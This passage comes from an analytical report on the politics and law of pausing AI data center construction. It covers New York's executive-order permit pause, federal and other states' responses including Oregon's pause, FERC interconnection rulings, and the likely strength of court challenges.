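In Texas, Republican Governor Greg Abbott called for a ban on new AI data centers in rural neighborhoods and wanted the industry to pay more of its infrastructure costs, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*. In September, though, the state's utility regulators adopted weaker rules for connecting data centers than they had proposed in March. They dropped a non-refundable connection fee and gave developers more time to start drawing power, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026).

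Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed in December 2025 to let local governments refuse data centers. In January 2026 Arizona's Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, called for ending her state's data center tax exemption and adding a charge on the water the centers use. Developers can still expect faster permits in those states than in New York, but the lower taxes may not last much longer.

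### Could the pause help China?

Trump's warning about China conflicts with his claim that Alabama and Texas will get the projects, because the United States loses computing power only if developers delay projects, shrink them or move them abroad.

The amounts at stake in New York are also small by national standards. Lease commitments for American data centers passed $850 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web. Stream's $19.4 billion project at STAMP equals about 2 percent of that, though the comparison is rough because lease commitments are rent and the project's cost is mostly construction and equipment. In the same quarter, local opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 projects around the country without action by a governor. Those projects were worth about $130 billion, nearly seven times the cost of the STAMP project.

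The investor Bill Ackman made the same argument as Trump, writing that "China is not putting moratoriums on data centers". *Trump criticises New York's data centre ban amid AI boom* (Combs, 2026) reports a better argument from Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, who said New York might start a trend of governors closing their states to AI infrastructure. The national security case against the order depends mostly on whether other states copy it, because a pause in one state hardly matters to a race with China, but pauses in twenty might, particularly if Virginia and Texas were among them.

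### What other federal officials said and did

Few federal officials seem to have commented on the order itself. Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended the industry at an Amazon Web Services event in Washington, urging the audience to correct what he saw as misinformation and to be "over-the-top proud" of their work. Combs reported these remarks alongside Trump's post, but they were not about New York. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, thanked Hochul and argued that a moratorium would give lawmakers time to write strong protections.

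Trump returned to the subject on August 31 but took no action. He urged communities to "let Data Reign" and wrote that they should refuse data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", according to ABC7 New York's *'Let Data Reign'* (2026). Dalban reported that the moratorium was still in force in early December.

### The campaign against state AI laws

Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at replacing state AI laws with a single national standard. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. He also asked White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

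The order barred those advisers from proposing to override state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", with an exception for general permitting reforms. The Next Web calls this an "awkward wrinkle", because it leaves roughly what Hochul regulated to the states. The exemption is narrower than that implies, since it limits what the advisers may ask Congress for but doesn't forbid the task force to sue. The advisers could also still propose a federal bill that speeds up permits for all construction, which could affect data centers.

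Still, the campaign's main targets are laws about how companies build and use AI models. New York's pause regulates generators, water and wetlands, and it would apply equally to a 50 MW data center that stored bank records. The courts would have to decide whether federal law could override it on other grounds.

The Next Web cites the Senate's 99–1 vote against overriding state AI laws as evidence that the campaign has gone badly. In that vote, held in July 2025, the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. The idea's lack of support in Congress then helps explain why Trump turned to an executive order five months later. The administration was still pushing for a national standard in July 2026.

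### Where Trump and Hochul agree

While attacking the order, Trump wrote that data centers "must pay for their own Water and Power", with anything left over going back to the state and the local community. Axios noted that he and Hochul both already supported making companies pay for the energy they demand.

They differ on how to make companies pay. Trump has relied mainly on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which he began promoting in February 2026. Combs describes it as a verbal commitment by several AI, technology and data center companies to provide for their own power needs. The pledge doesn't cover developers who never made it, and no federal rule seems to make it binding.

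Hochul wants binding terms, but the PSC hasn't set them yet. Neither politician has so far made any data center in New York pay more for power, but Hochul's approach is more likely to do so eventually because the PSC can write its terms into utilities' rates and contracts.

Trump has also worked with Democrats on electricity costs. In January he and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania pressed the neighboring grid operator, PJM, to make temporary changes to hold down bills.

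### Who connects large customers to the grid

In the administration's most ambitious proposal, Wright asked FERC in October 2025 to take charge of connecting customers of more than 20 MW to the interstate transmission grid. States and their utilities had traditionally handled these connections. FERC considered the request in docket RM26-4.

On June 18, 2026, FERC told NYISO and other regional grid operators to revisit their own rules instead of taking that step itself. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, reported that the decision fell short of what the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". The Department of Energy (2026) still applauded it. Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, reported that Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions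 if the operators failed to address its concerns.

In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large customers that had not brought enough new generation. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that the commission thought the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. The plan was close to what Trump and Hochul both say they want, which is for data centers to supply their own power or accept worse service. If a regional grid operator can't impose such rules because they fall partly under state jurisdiction, state regulators like the PSC become more important.

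Major grid operators filed new proposals with FERC on November 16. PJM wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC does not appear to have revived the idea of taking over the interconnection process.

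A federal takeover would not have lifted Hochul's pause. A developer might have gotten a grid connection sooner, on terms the PSC did not control, but would still have needed DEC's permission to run large generators or take water from a lake. The takeover would have had a bigger effect on the PSC's case about costs.

### Views that cross party lines

Data centers have divided both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026) reported that officials "across party lines" were looking for ways to restrain an industry to which many states had recently offered tax breaks. Combs cites a Gallup poll that helps explain why. It found that seven in ten Americans oppose data centers near their homes, a majority too large to come from one party.

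Abbott and DeSantis, both Republican governors, favor limits without a statewide pause. Their proposals rely on letting localities refuse data centers, restricting particular areas and raising charges. Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, wanted a similar approach for New York, and Hochul herself held a similar position in May.

Many Democrats are also wary of a moratorium. Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed one in April. According to *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills in September that tightened regulation of data centers, but he never supported a pause. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, also a Democrat, promised to give the industry "policy certainty" and said in his platform that data centers add value to the state's energy infrastructure. More than three-quarters of Californians oppose new data centers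 in their region. Both men are therefore well out of step with voters on this issue, perhaps because California depends so heavily on technology companies.

Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill earlier in 2026 to pause new data centers nationwide. Axios reports that the pause would last until Congress passes sweeping legislation on AI safety, covering subjects from civil rights to consumer protection. Hochul's pause ends when the state understands how data centers affect the grid and the environment, whereas the bill would use a pause to force Congress to act on AI itself.

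### Have other states followed New York?

Three weeks after the order, other states had mostly not followed New York. Aton (2026) wrote in *Coming to a county near you* on August 5 that governors and state lawmakers everywhere had been "iffy" about doing so, even though at least one city or county in most states had by then moved to pause construction. Oregon has since come closest to following New York.

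| State | Action after July 14, 2026 | Statewide pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Governor paused requests for state land on September 8 and environmental permits on October 9 | In effect, until July 2027 |
| Virginia | A state senator proposed a three-year moratorium in October | Proposed |
| California | Governor signed several regulatory bills in September | No, but campaigners want one in 2027 |
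| Texas | Regulators adopted softer connection rules in September | No |

#### Oregon

Earlier in 2026, Oregon had passed a law making new data centers ineligible for property tax relief under the state's enterprise zone program until 90 days after the 2027 legislative session, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026). Supporters wanted to give an advisory committee appointed by Governor Tina Kotek, a Democrat, time to study the industry.

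Kotek then changed her position in stages, much as Hochul had. At first she supported only local moratoriums, and her office said the state "lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium". She planned to wait for the committee's advice before deciding what to ask the legislature for. On September 8, during her re-election campaign, she endorsed a moratorium, according to KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026). She told a rally that day that she wanted lawmakers to pass one in 2027, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026).

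The same day, Oregon Governor Kotek ordered state agencies to stop acting on requests to lease, buy or cross state land for data centers. The pause ends on July 1, 2027, unless the governor or the legislature acts sooner, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*. Two days after the order, Sierra (2026) reported in *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* that local officials in eastern Oregon, where Amazon has many of its centers, doubted that her efforts would slow construction there.

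Gov. Kotek went much further on October 9, when she told Oregon's environmental regulator to stop approving new air and water pollution permits for data center projects, including expansions, until the following July. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026) describes this as a moratorium in all but name. The industry criticized the decision, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026).

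Like Hochul, Kotek could not forbid construction outright, so she withheld environmental permits that large data centers usually need. Oregon's version has an end date, unlike New York's, and it covers federal air and water permits that the state issues. It is unclear whether Kotek took the idea from Hochul. The resemblance and the timing suggest she may have, since her office had earlier said the state had no power to impose a moratorium. But she was also facing an election and a rally of several hundred people who wanted one.

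Oregon is a better test than New York of whether pauses slow the industry. It has more than 120 data centers, about as many as New York, but some of Oregon's are very large, and companies are still expanding there.

#### Virginia and the bills in other legislatures

Data Center Dynamics' *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* links to an October 15 headline about the proposed three-year pause in Virginia. The pause would have a far greater effect than either governor's order if it passed, but that looks unlikely because some Virginia counties depend on data center revenue.

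Lawmakers in at least 14 states, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, introduced bills in 2026 to pause data center construction statewide, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. data center freeze adds to growing state backlash*. Most of these bills came before Hochul's order, so they can't have been based on it. Lists of them also include quite different measures. The Star's *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026) included a Georgia bill to stop cities and counties from issuing permits until March 2027, a Maryland bill to ban new centers until lawmakers passed rules on building them beside power plants, and a Michigan resolution that would have paused only state incentives.

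Supporters expected the order to influence other states. Senator Kristen Gonzalez told Axios that it would "certainly support" other governors considering similar proposals, and one advocate told Inside Climate News that it would press governors to issue their own, perhaps more aggressive, orders. Almost a dozen other governors of both parties have signed orders restricting data center development or tax incentives, according to the journalist Lansing, but most of those orders do not appear to impose a statewide pause.

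Few legislatures meet in the second half of the year, so lawmakers outside New York have had little chance to respond to the order. The sessions that begin in January 2027 will better show how they respond, especially in Oregon, where Kotek has asked for a statutory moratorium and her own pause is due to expire that July.

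## Whether the order could be overturned in court

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over Executive Order 62. A developer's strongest claim would be that Hochul told DEC to ignore deadlines that the legislature wrote into state law. Claims under the federal Constitution look much weaker, at least while the pause is short. Even a developer who won would probably get only a decision on its application, and DEC could still refuse the permit.

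### What lawyers have said

In July, Thompson Hine called legal challenges "likely" and said they could concern vested property rights, contracts, applications already under review, and the limits of executive power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) adds two questions: whether the order creates new regulatory requirements without formal rulemaking, and whether similar projects could be treated differently because of the status of their applications. Neither firm predicts who would win or cites a court decision.

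The most developed opinion on the state's side, Elkin's *A Pause on Proof-of-Work* (2022), predates the order. Elkin concluded that New York's executive branch could pause permits for fossil-fuel plants that power cryptocurrency mines while DEC prepared a GEIS. He relied on SEQRA, the state's 2019 climate law and the earlier pause on fracking, and thought legal challenges would not be particularly strong, according to Observer-Review's *Paper looks at NY state authority on climate rules*. Hochul eventually imposed that pause by signing a statute (described in Hunton's *New York Enacts Crypto Mining Moratorium*), so the courts never had to rule on Elkin's theory.

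### The deadlines DEC has to meet

Article 70 of the Environmental Conservation Law, the Uniform Procedures law, limits how long DEC can take to process a permit application. One of the legislature's stated aims was "to establish reasonable time periods" for agencies to act, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Environmental Conservation Law Section 70-0103*. The table gives the main limits.

| What DEC must decide | Time limit | When the clock starts |
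|---|---|---|
| Whether an application is complete | 15 days, or 60 for some permits | DEC receives the application |
| Whether to hold a public hearing | 60 days | The application is complete |
| A minor project | 45 days | The application is complete |
| A major project without a hearing | 90 days | The application is complete |
| A project that had a hearing | 60 days | DEC receives the full hearing record |

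If DEC misses the deadline for deciding whether an application is complete, the application counts as complete. If it misses the deadline for a final decision, the applicant can send the commissioner a notice by certified mail. DEC then has five working days to act. If it doesn't, the law treats the permit as granted on standard conditions, according to the New York State Senate's *Time periods for department action on permit applications*.

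DEC can ask for more information at any time, but New York State Senate's *Special provisions* shows that asking does not extend the deadlines. Requiring an applicant to disclose whether a project involves a data center, as the order allows, therefore doesn't give DEC more time. The applicant and DEC can agree in writing to extend a deadline for good cause, and developers who want to stay on good terms with the department may well do that.

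Suppose a developer applied on August 3, 2026, for a permit subject to the 15-day limit, and DEC set the application aside without replying. If nothing suspended the deadlines, the application became complete on August 18 and DEC's 90 days ended on November 16. If the commissioner received the developer's notice on November 18 and DEC still did nothing, the developer could claim to have a permit after November 25.

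The law does not allow automatic approval of certain hazardous waste and Title V air permits if it would violate the terms on which the federal government lets New York issue them. A large data center's backup generators may require a Title V permit, so a developer might be unable to get its most important permit this way. The developer could still ask a court to order DEC to decide.

### Does the hold break those deadlines?

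Beveridge & Diamond reads the order as directing DEC to pause its review of incomplete applications. If DEC does that, it cannot send the notice the law requires within 15 or 60 days. A governor can direct state agencies but cannot suspend a statute without authority from the legislature. New York's Executive Law lets governors suspend statutes temporarily during a declared disaster emergency, but the law firms' accounts of the order do not mention such a declaration.

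The state's best answer is that the Uniform Procedures law stops the deadlines for a final decision while DEC waits for another agency's final environmental impact statement and findings. The state can argue that this stops DEC's deadlines until DPS finishes the GEIS.

This argument has gaps. The suspension applies to final decisions but not to the earlier deadline for finding an application complete. It also covers only statements and findings "related to a proposed project" that SEQRA may require. The state would have to persuade a court that this includes an industry-wide study conducted as part of a case about grid connections. If a town had already finished a full environmental impact statement for a data center, the developer could argue that SEQRA required nothing more.

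DEC could avoid much of the conflict by continuing to check applications and telling applicants what is missing. Many data center applications are incomplete because the local environmental review has not gone far enough. DEC's rules also require an application deemed complete by default to satisfy SEQRA. But DEC would have trouble calling an application incomplete solely because the statewide GEIS was unfinished, since the applicant cannot supply it.

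The deadline claim is therefore strong for a developer with a finished local review and complete paperwork, but much weaker for TeraWulf in Lansing, which has not yet submitted its updated studies to the town.

### How far a governor can go

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has set limits on executive orders. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), it struck down Governor Hugh Carey's order requiring many state employees to disclose their finances and restricting their outside activities, because the order went beyond what the legislature had enacted. In *Clark v. Cuomo* (1985), it upheld Governor Mario Cuomo's order for a voter registration program in state agencies, because the program served a policy the legislature had already adopted.

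Hochul's lawyers would compare her order to the one in *Clark*. They would cite SEQRA and the climate law, which requires agencies to consider greenhouse gas emissions when they issue permits. A developer would cite *Rapp* and argue that neither law authorizes a freeze on one industry's projects above 50 MW.

The other leading case is *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which the Court of Appeals threw out a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking. The court held that the council had made policy that belonged to the legislature. It considered four things:

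- whether the council had weighed economic and social interests instead of applying its expertise in health
- whether it had written a new code with little guidance from the legislature
- whether the legislature had tried and failed to agree on the subject
- whether the rules required technical expertise

*Boreali* concerned an agency's regulations, so a court might not apply it directly to a governor's instructions. But DEC carries out those instructions, and in *LeadingAge New York v. Shah* (2018) the Court of Appeals applied the *Boreali* test to Health Department rules that followed an executive order. The court upheld a limit on the use of state money for executives' pay and struck down a limit that also covered private money.

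The results for Hochul's order would be mixed. The 50 MW threshold and the exemption for manufacturers look like economic policy. Studying water and air pollution is well within DEC's expertise, but studying the grid is not. The legislature's record is unusual because lawmakers agreed on a moratorium, but on different terms and in a bill that had not become law. The state could argue that the bill shows lawmakers wanted a pause, while a developer could argue that they thought a pause required a statute.

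New York has itself argued in court that an executive can't order officials to ignore permit deadlines. It joined other states in suing over President Trump's 2025 pause on wind energy permits. The states objected partly because the pause made federal officials disregard legal requirements on the timing of decisions, and a judge let those claims proceed (Carter Ledyard & Milburn, 2025). In December 2025, another federal judge ruled for the states. That ruling rested on a federal statute that doesn't bind New York's agencies, but a developer challenging the moratorium could still cite the state's own arguments.

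#### Rulemaking and equal treatment

The State Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to publish proposed rules and take comments. It exempts the governor, so a developer suing under it would have to argue that DEC adopted a rule by applying the hold. In New York courts, a fixed, general principle counts as a rule if an agency applies it regardless of individual facts, and an automatic hold on every covered application fits that description fairly well. The state would reply that DEC made no choice of its own and that the hold is only a temporary procedure.

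An equal treatment claim is much less promising. Courts normally require only that an economic regulation have a rational basis, and new rules commonly exempt applications that had reached a certain stage by a certain date.

### Vested rights

Under New York law, a developer generally gains a vested right to finish a project once it has a valid permit and, relying on that permit, has done substantial construction and spent substantial money. The Court of Appeals applied this test in *Town of Orangetown v. Magee* (1996), where a town had revoked a building permit.

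The order mostly avoids interfering with vested rights because it doesn't affect permits already issued. A developer who has only bought land and paid for studies has no vested right, so Stream's payments toward its site at STAMP would not entitle it to a DEC permit. A developer who has started building under a town permit has a more sympathetic case, but the right to build under one permit doesn't normally include a right to receive another.

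A narrow exception covers applicants if officials delayed their permits in bad faith until the rules changed. To qualify, a developer would need evidence that DEC deliberately stalled its application before July 14.

### Taking of property

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and a regulation can count as a taking. If a regulation leaves land with some value, courts usually follow *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) and weigh the regulation's economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

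In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that moratoriums that had stopped building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months were not automatically a taking. The Court added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. Hochul's order has no fixed end, so a takings claim would become stronger if the review took a long time. That is a concern because DEC's study of cryptocurrency mining is already overdue. Its deadline was November 2023, according to Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024).

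For now the losses look too small to support a takings claim. If Stream had already paid the full $142 million for its site, a year's delay at a 7 percent cost of capital would cost it about $10 million, or 7 percent of the price. Courts have rejected takings claims over far larger losses. The land could also still hold a factory or a data center below 50 MW. Even if a claim succeeded, the usual remedy is money, which would not end the pause.

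The contract claim that Thompson Hine mentions has a similar problem. The Constitution limits state laws that substantially impair existing contracts, but the order delays a project without changing what the parties owe each other.

### Interstate commerce

Courts are most suspicious of state laws that favor local businesses over outsiders. The order treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike, and it mainly burdens construction in New York. The exemption for accredited New York colleges might look like favoritism, but the broader research exemption would probably also cover out-of-state universities.

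Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can strike down a law that doesn't discriminate against interstate commerce if its burden on that commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Developers would struggle to prove this, especially since the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's pork standards in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Business groups have warned that data centers will go to other states, which suggests that interstate commerce in computing would continue.

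### Federal preemption

A federal law overrides a state measure if Congress intended that result, or if the two conflict. The president can't override state law just by announcing a policy. In January 2026, the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI laws, as Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* describes. The task force would still need a federal statute or a constitutional ground to get New York's order overturned.

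Michael Gerrard, a Columbia law professor, told Newsday that throwing out most state environmental laws would be "an uphill climb". He was speaking about the administration's earlier campaign against state climate laws, but his reason, that states have long regulated the environment, applies here too. The permit pause also doesn't regulate the electricity matters that the Federal Power Act reserves to FERC.

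Federal deadlines could cause the state more trouble. Under the Clean Water Act, a state must act on a request for a wetland project's water quality certification within a reasonable time, at most a year, or lose the right to object. In 2018, DEC lost a pipeline case in which a federal appeals court held that the year begins when the state receives the request, even if DEC considers it incomplete.

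A developer who asked for certification on July 20, 2026, could therefore claim by July 20, 2027, that New York had waived it. DEC could prevent this by refusing certification in time. Even with a waiver, the developer would still need any required state wetlands permit. The Clean Air Act sets time limits for major air permits, but those generally start only once the application is complete.

### Who could sue, and when

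The best plaintiff is a developer whose application DEC has refused to process, as lawsuits over New York's pause on fracking show. Governor David Paterson imposed that pause by executive order in 2010, and Governor Andrew Cuomo extended it. In *Morabito v. Martens*, a state appeals court dismissed a landowner's challenge to the statewide prohibition because he had not applied for a permit or shown that he could meet the requirements, according to New York Appellate Digest's *PETITIONER LACKED STANDING TO CONTEST BAN ON FRACKING* (2017).

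In 2014 a trial judge dismissed two suits that sought to make the state finish the fracking review. A landowners' coalition that claimed 70,000 members brought one, and the trustee of a bankrupt energy company brought the other, according to Washington Examiner's *Court dismisses challenges to NY fracking review* (2014). The landowners had alleged only economic harm, which the judge held was outside the interests SEQRA protects, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Joint Landowners Coalition of New York v. Cuomo* (2014).

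These rulings did not decide whether Paterson's order was lawful, so they help Hochul less than the order's long survival might suggest. They also do not rule out a challenge by a data center developer. The Uniform Procedures law is partly meant to protect applicants from delay, so financial harm from a missed deadline should fall within the interests it protects.

Other possible plaintiffs have weaker positions. Plug Power could point to its delayed land sale, but Stream is the company that needs the permits. Genesee County's development agency would face New York's general rule against local public bodies suing the state over its policies. A trade association would need at least one member with standing to sue on its own.

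A developer would probably challenge the order through an Article 78 petition, which generally must be filed within four months. If that period began on the date of the order, it ended on November 16, 2026, because November 14 was a Saturday. The state could argue that a direct challenge to the order is now too late. A developer who applied later, or who demanded a decision and was refused, could argue that its four months began then.

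The deadline claim belongs in state court because federal courts can't order state officials to follow state law. States also have broad immunity from private suits in federal court. In a case over the fracking ban, a federal judge found the state and its agencies immune, according to Goldberg Segalla's *New York Federal Court Rejects Landowners Claimed Right to Drill*. A developer could still sue individual officials to stop an ongoing violation of federal law. The immunity doesn't block suits by the U.S. government, so the Justice Department could sue New York directly.

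### What a win would bring

A court could declare the hold invalid or order DEC to process one application. DEC would then decide whether the application was complete and whether the project met the legal standards. The court would not normally order DEC to grant a discretionary permit.

DEC has already refused permits to large energy users. In June 2022, a state court upheld DEC's authority under the climate law to deny a permit for the Danskammer power plant, according to Bitcoin Policy Institute's *New York Cryptocurrency Mining From Moratorium to Task Force*. Later that month, DEC refused to renew the air permit for Greenidge's plant on Seneca Lake and cited Elkin's paper, as State of the Planet (2022) reported. A court annulled the refusal in 2024 but sent the matter back to DEC instead of granting the permit.

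The state would also benefit from delay. If it appealed a ruling against it, New York's court rules would automatically suspend most orders requiring it to act, unless a court lifted the suspension. The GEIS may be finished in the second half of 2027, so a case filed in early 2027 could become moot before an appeals court ruled. For many developers, a lawsuit would cost money and damage goodwill without getting them a permit much sooner, which may be why none has filed one.

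### What changes if Hochul signs the bill

Signing the bill would largely remove the argument that Hochul acted without the legislature. The legislature can change its own deadlines, and a court would probably read a new, specific ban on issuing data center permits as overriding the older rule on automatic approval. Constitutional claims over property and commerce would remain, because they can be brought against statutes too.

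The order could still be challenged where it goes further than the bill. The bill spares projects already under construction and ends its pause after one year, while the order does neither. A developer with a half-built data center could argue that Hochul was stopping a project the legislature had chosen to protect. If DPS had not finished by the end of 2027, other developers could argue that she was extending a pause the legislature had limited to a year. The state would reply that the bill doesn't cancel the order, but it would be safer for the legislature to expressly approve a longer pause in any 2027 amendments.

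If Hochul vetoed the legislature's moratorium bill, the order would have no new statute to support it. A veto would also help a developer argue that she had rejected the legislature's moratorium and written her own.
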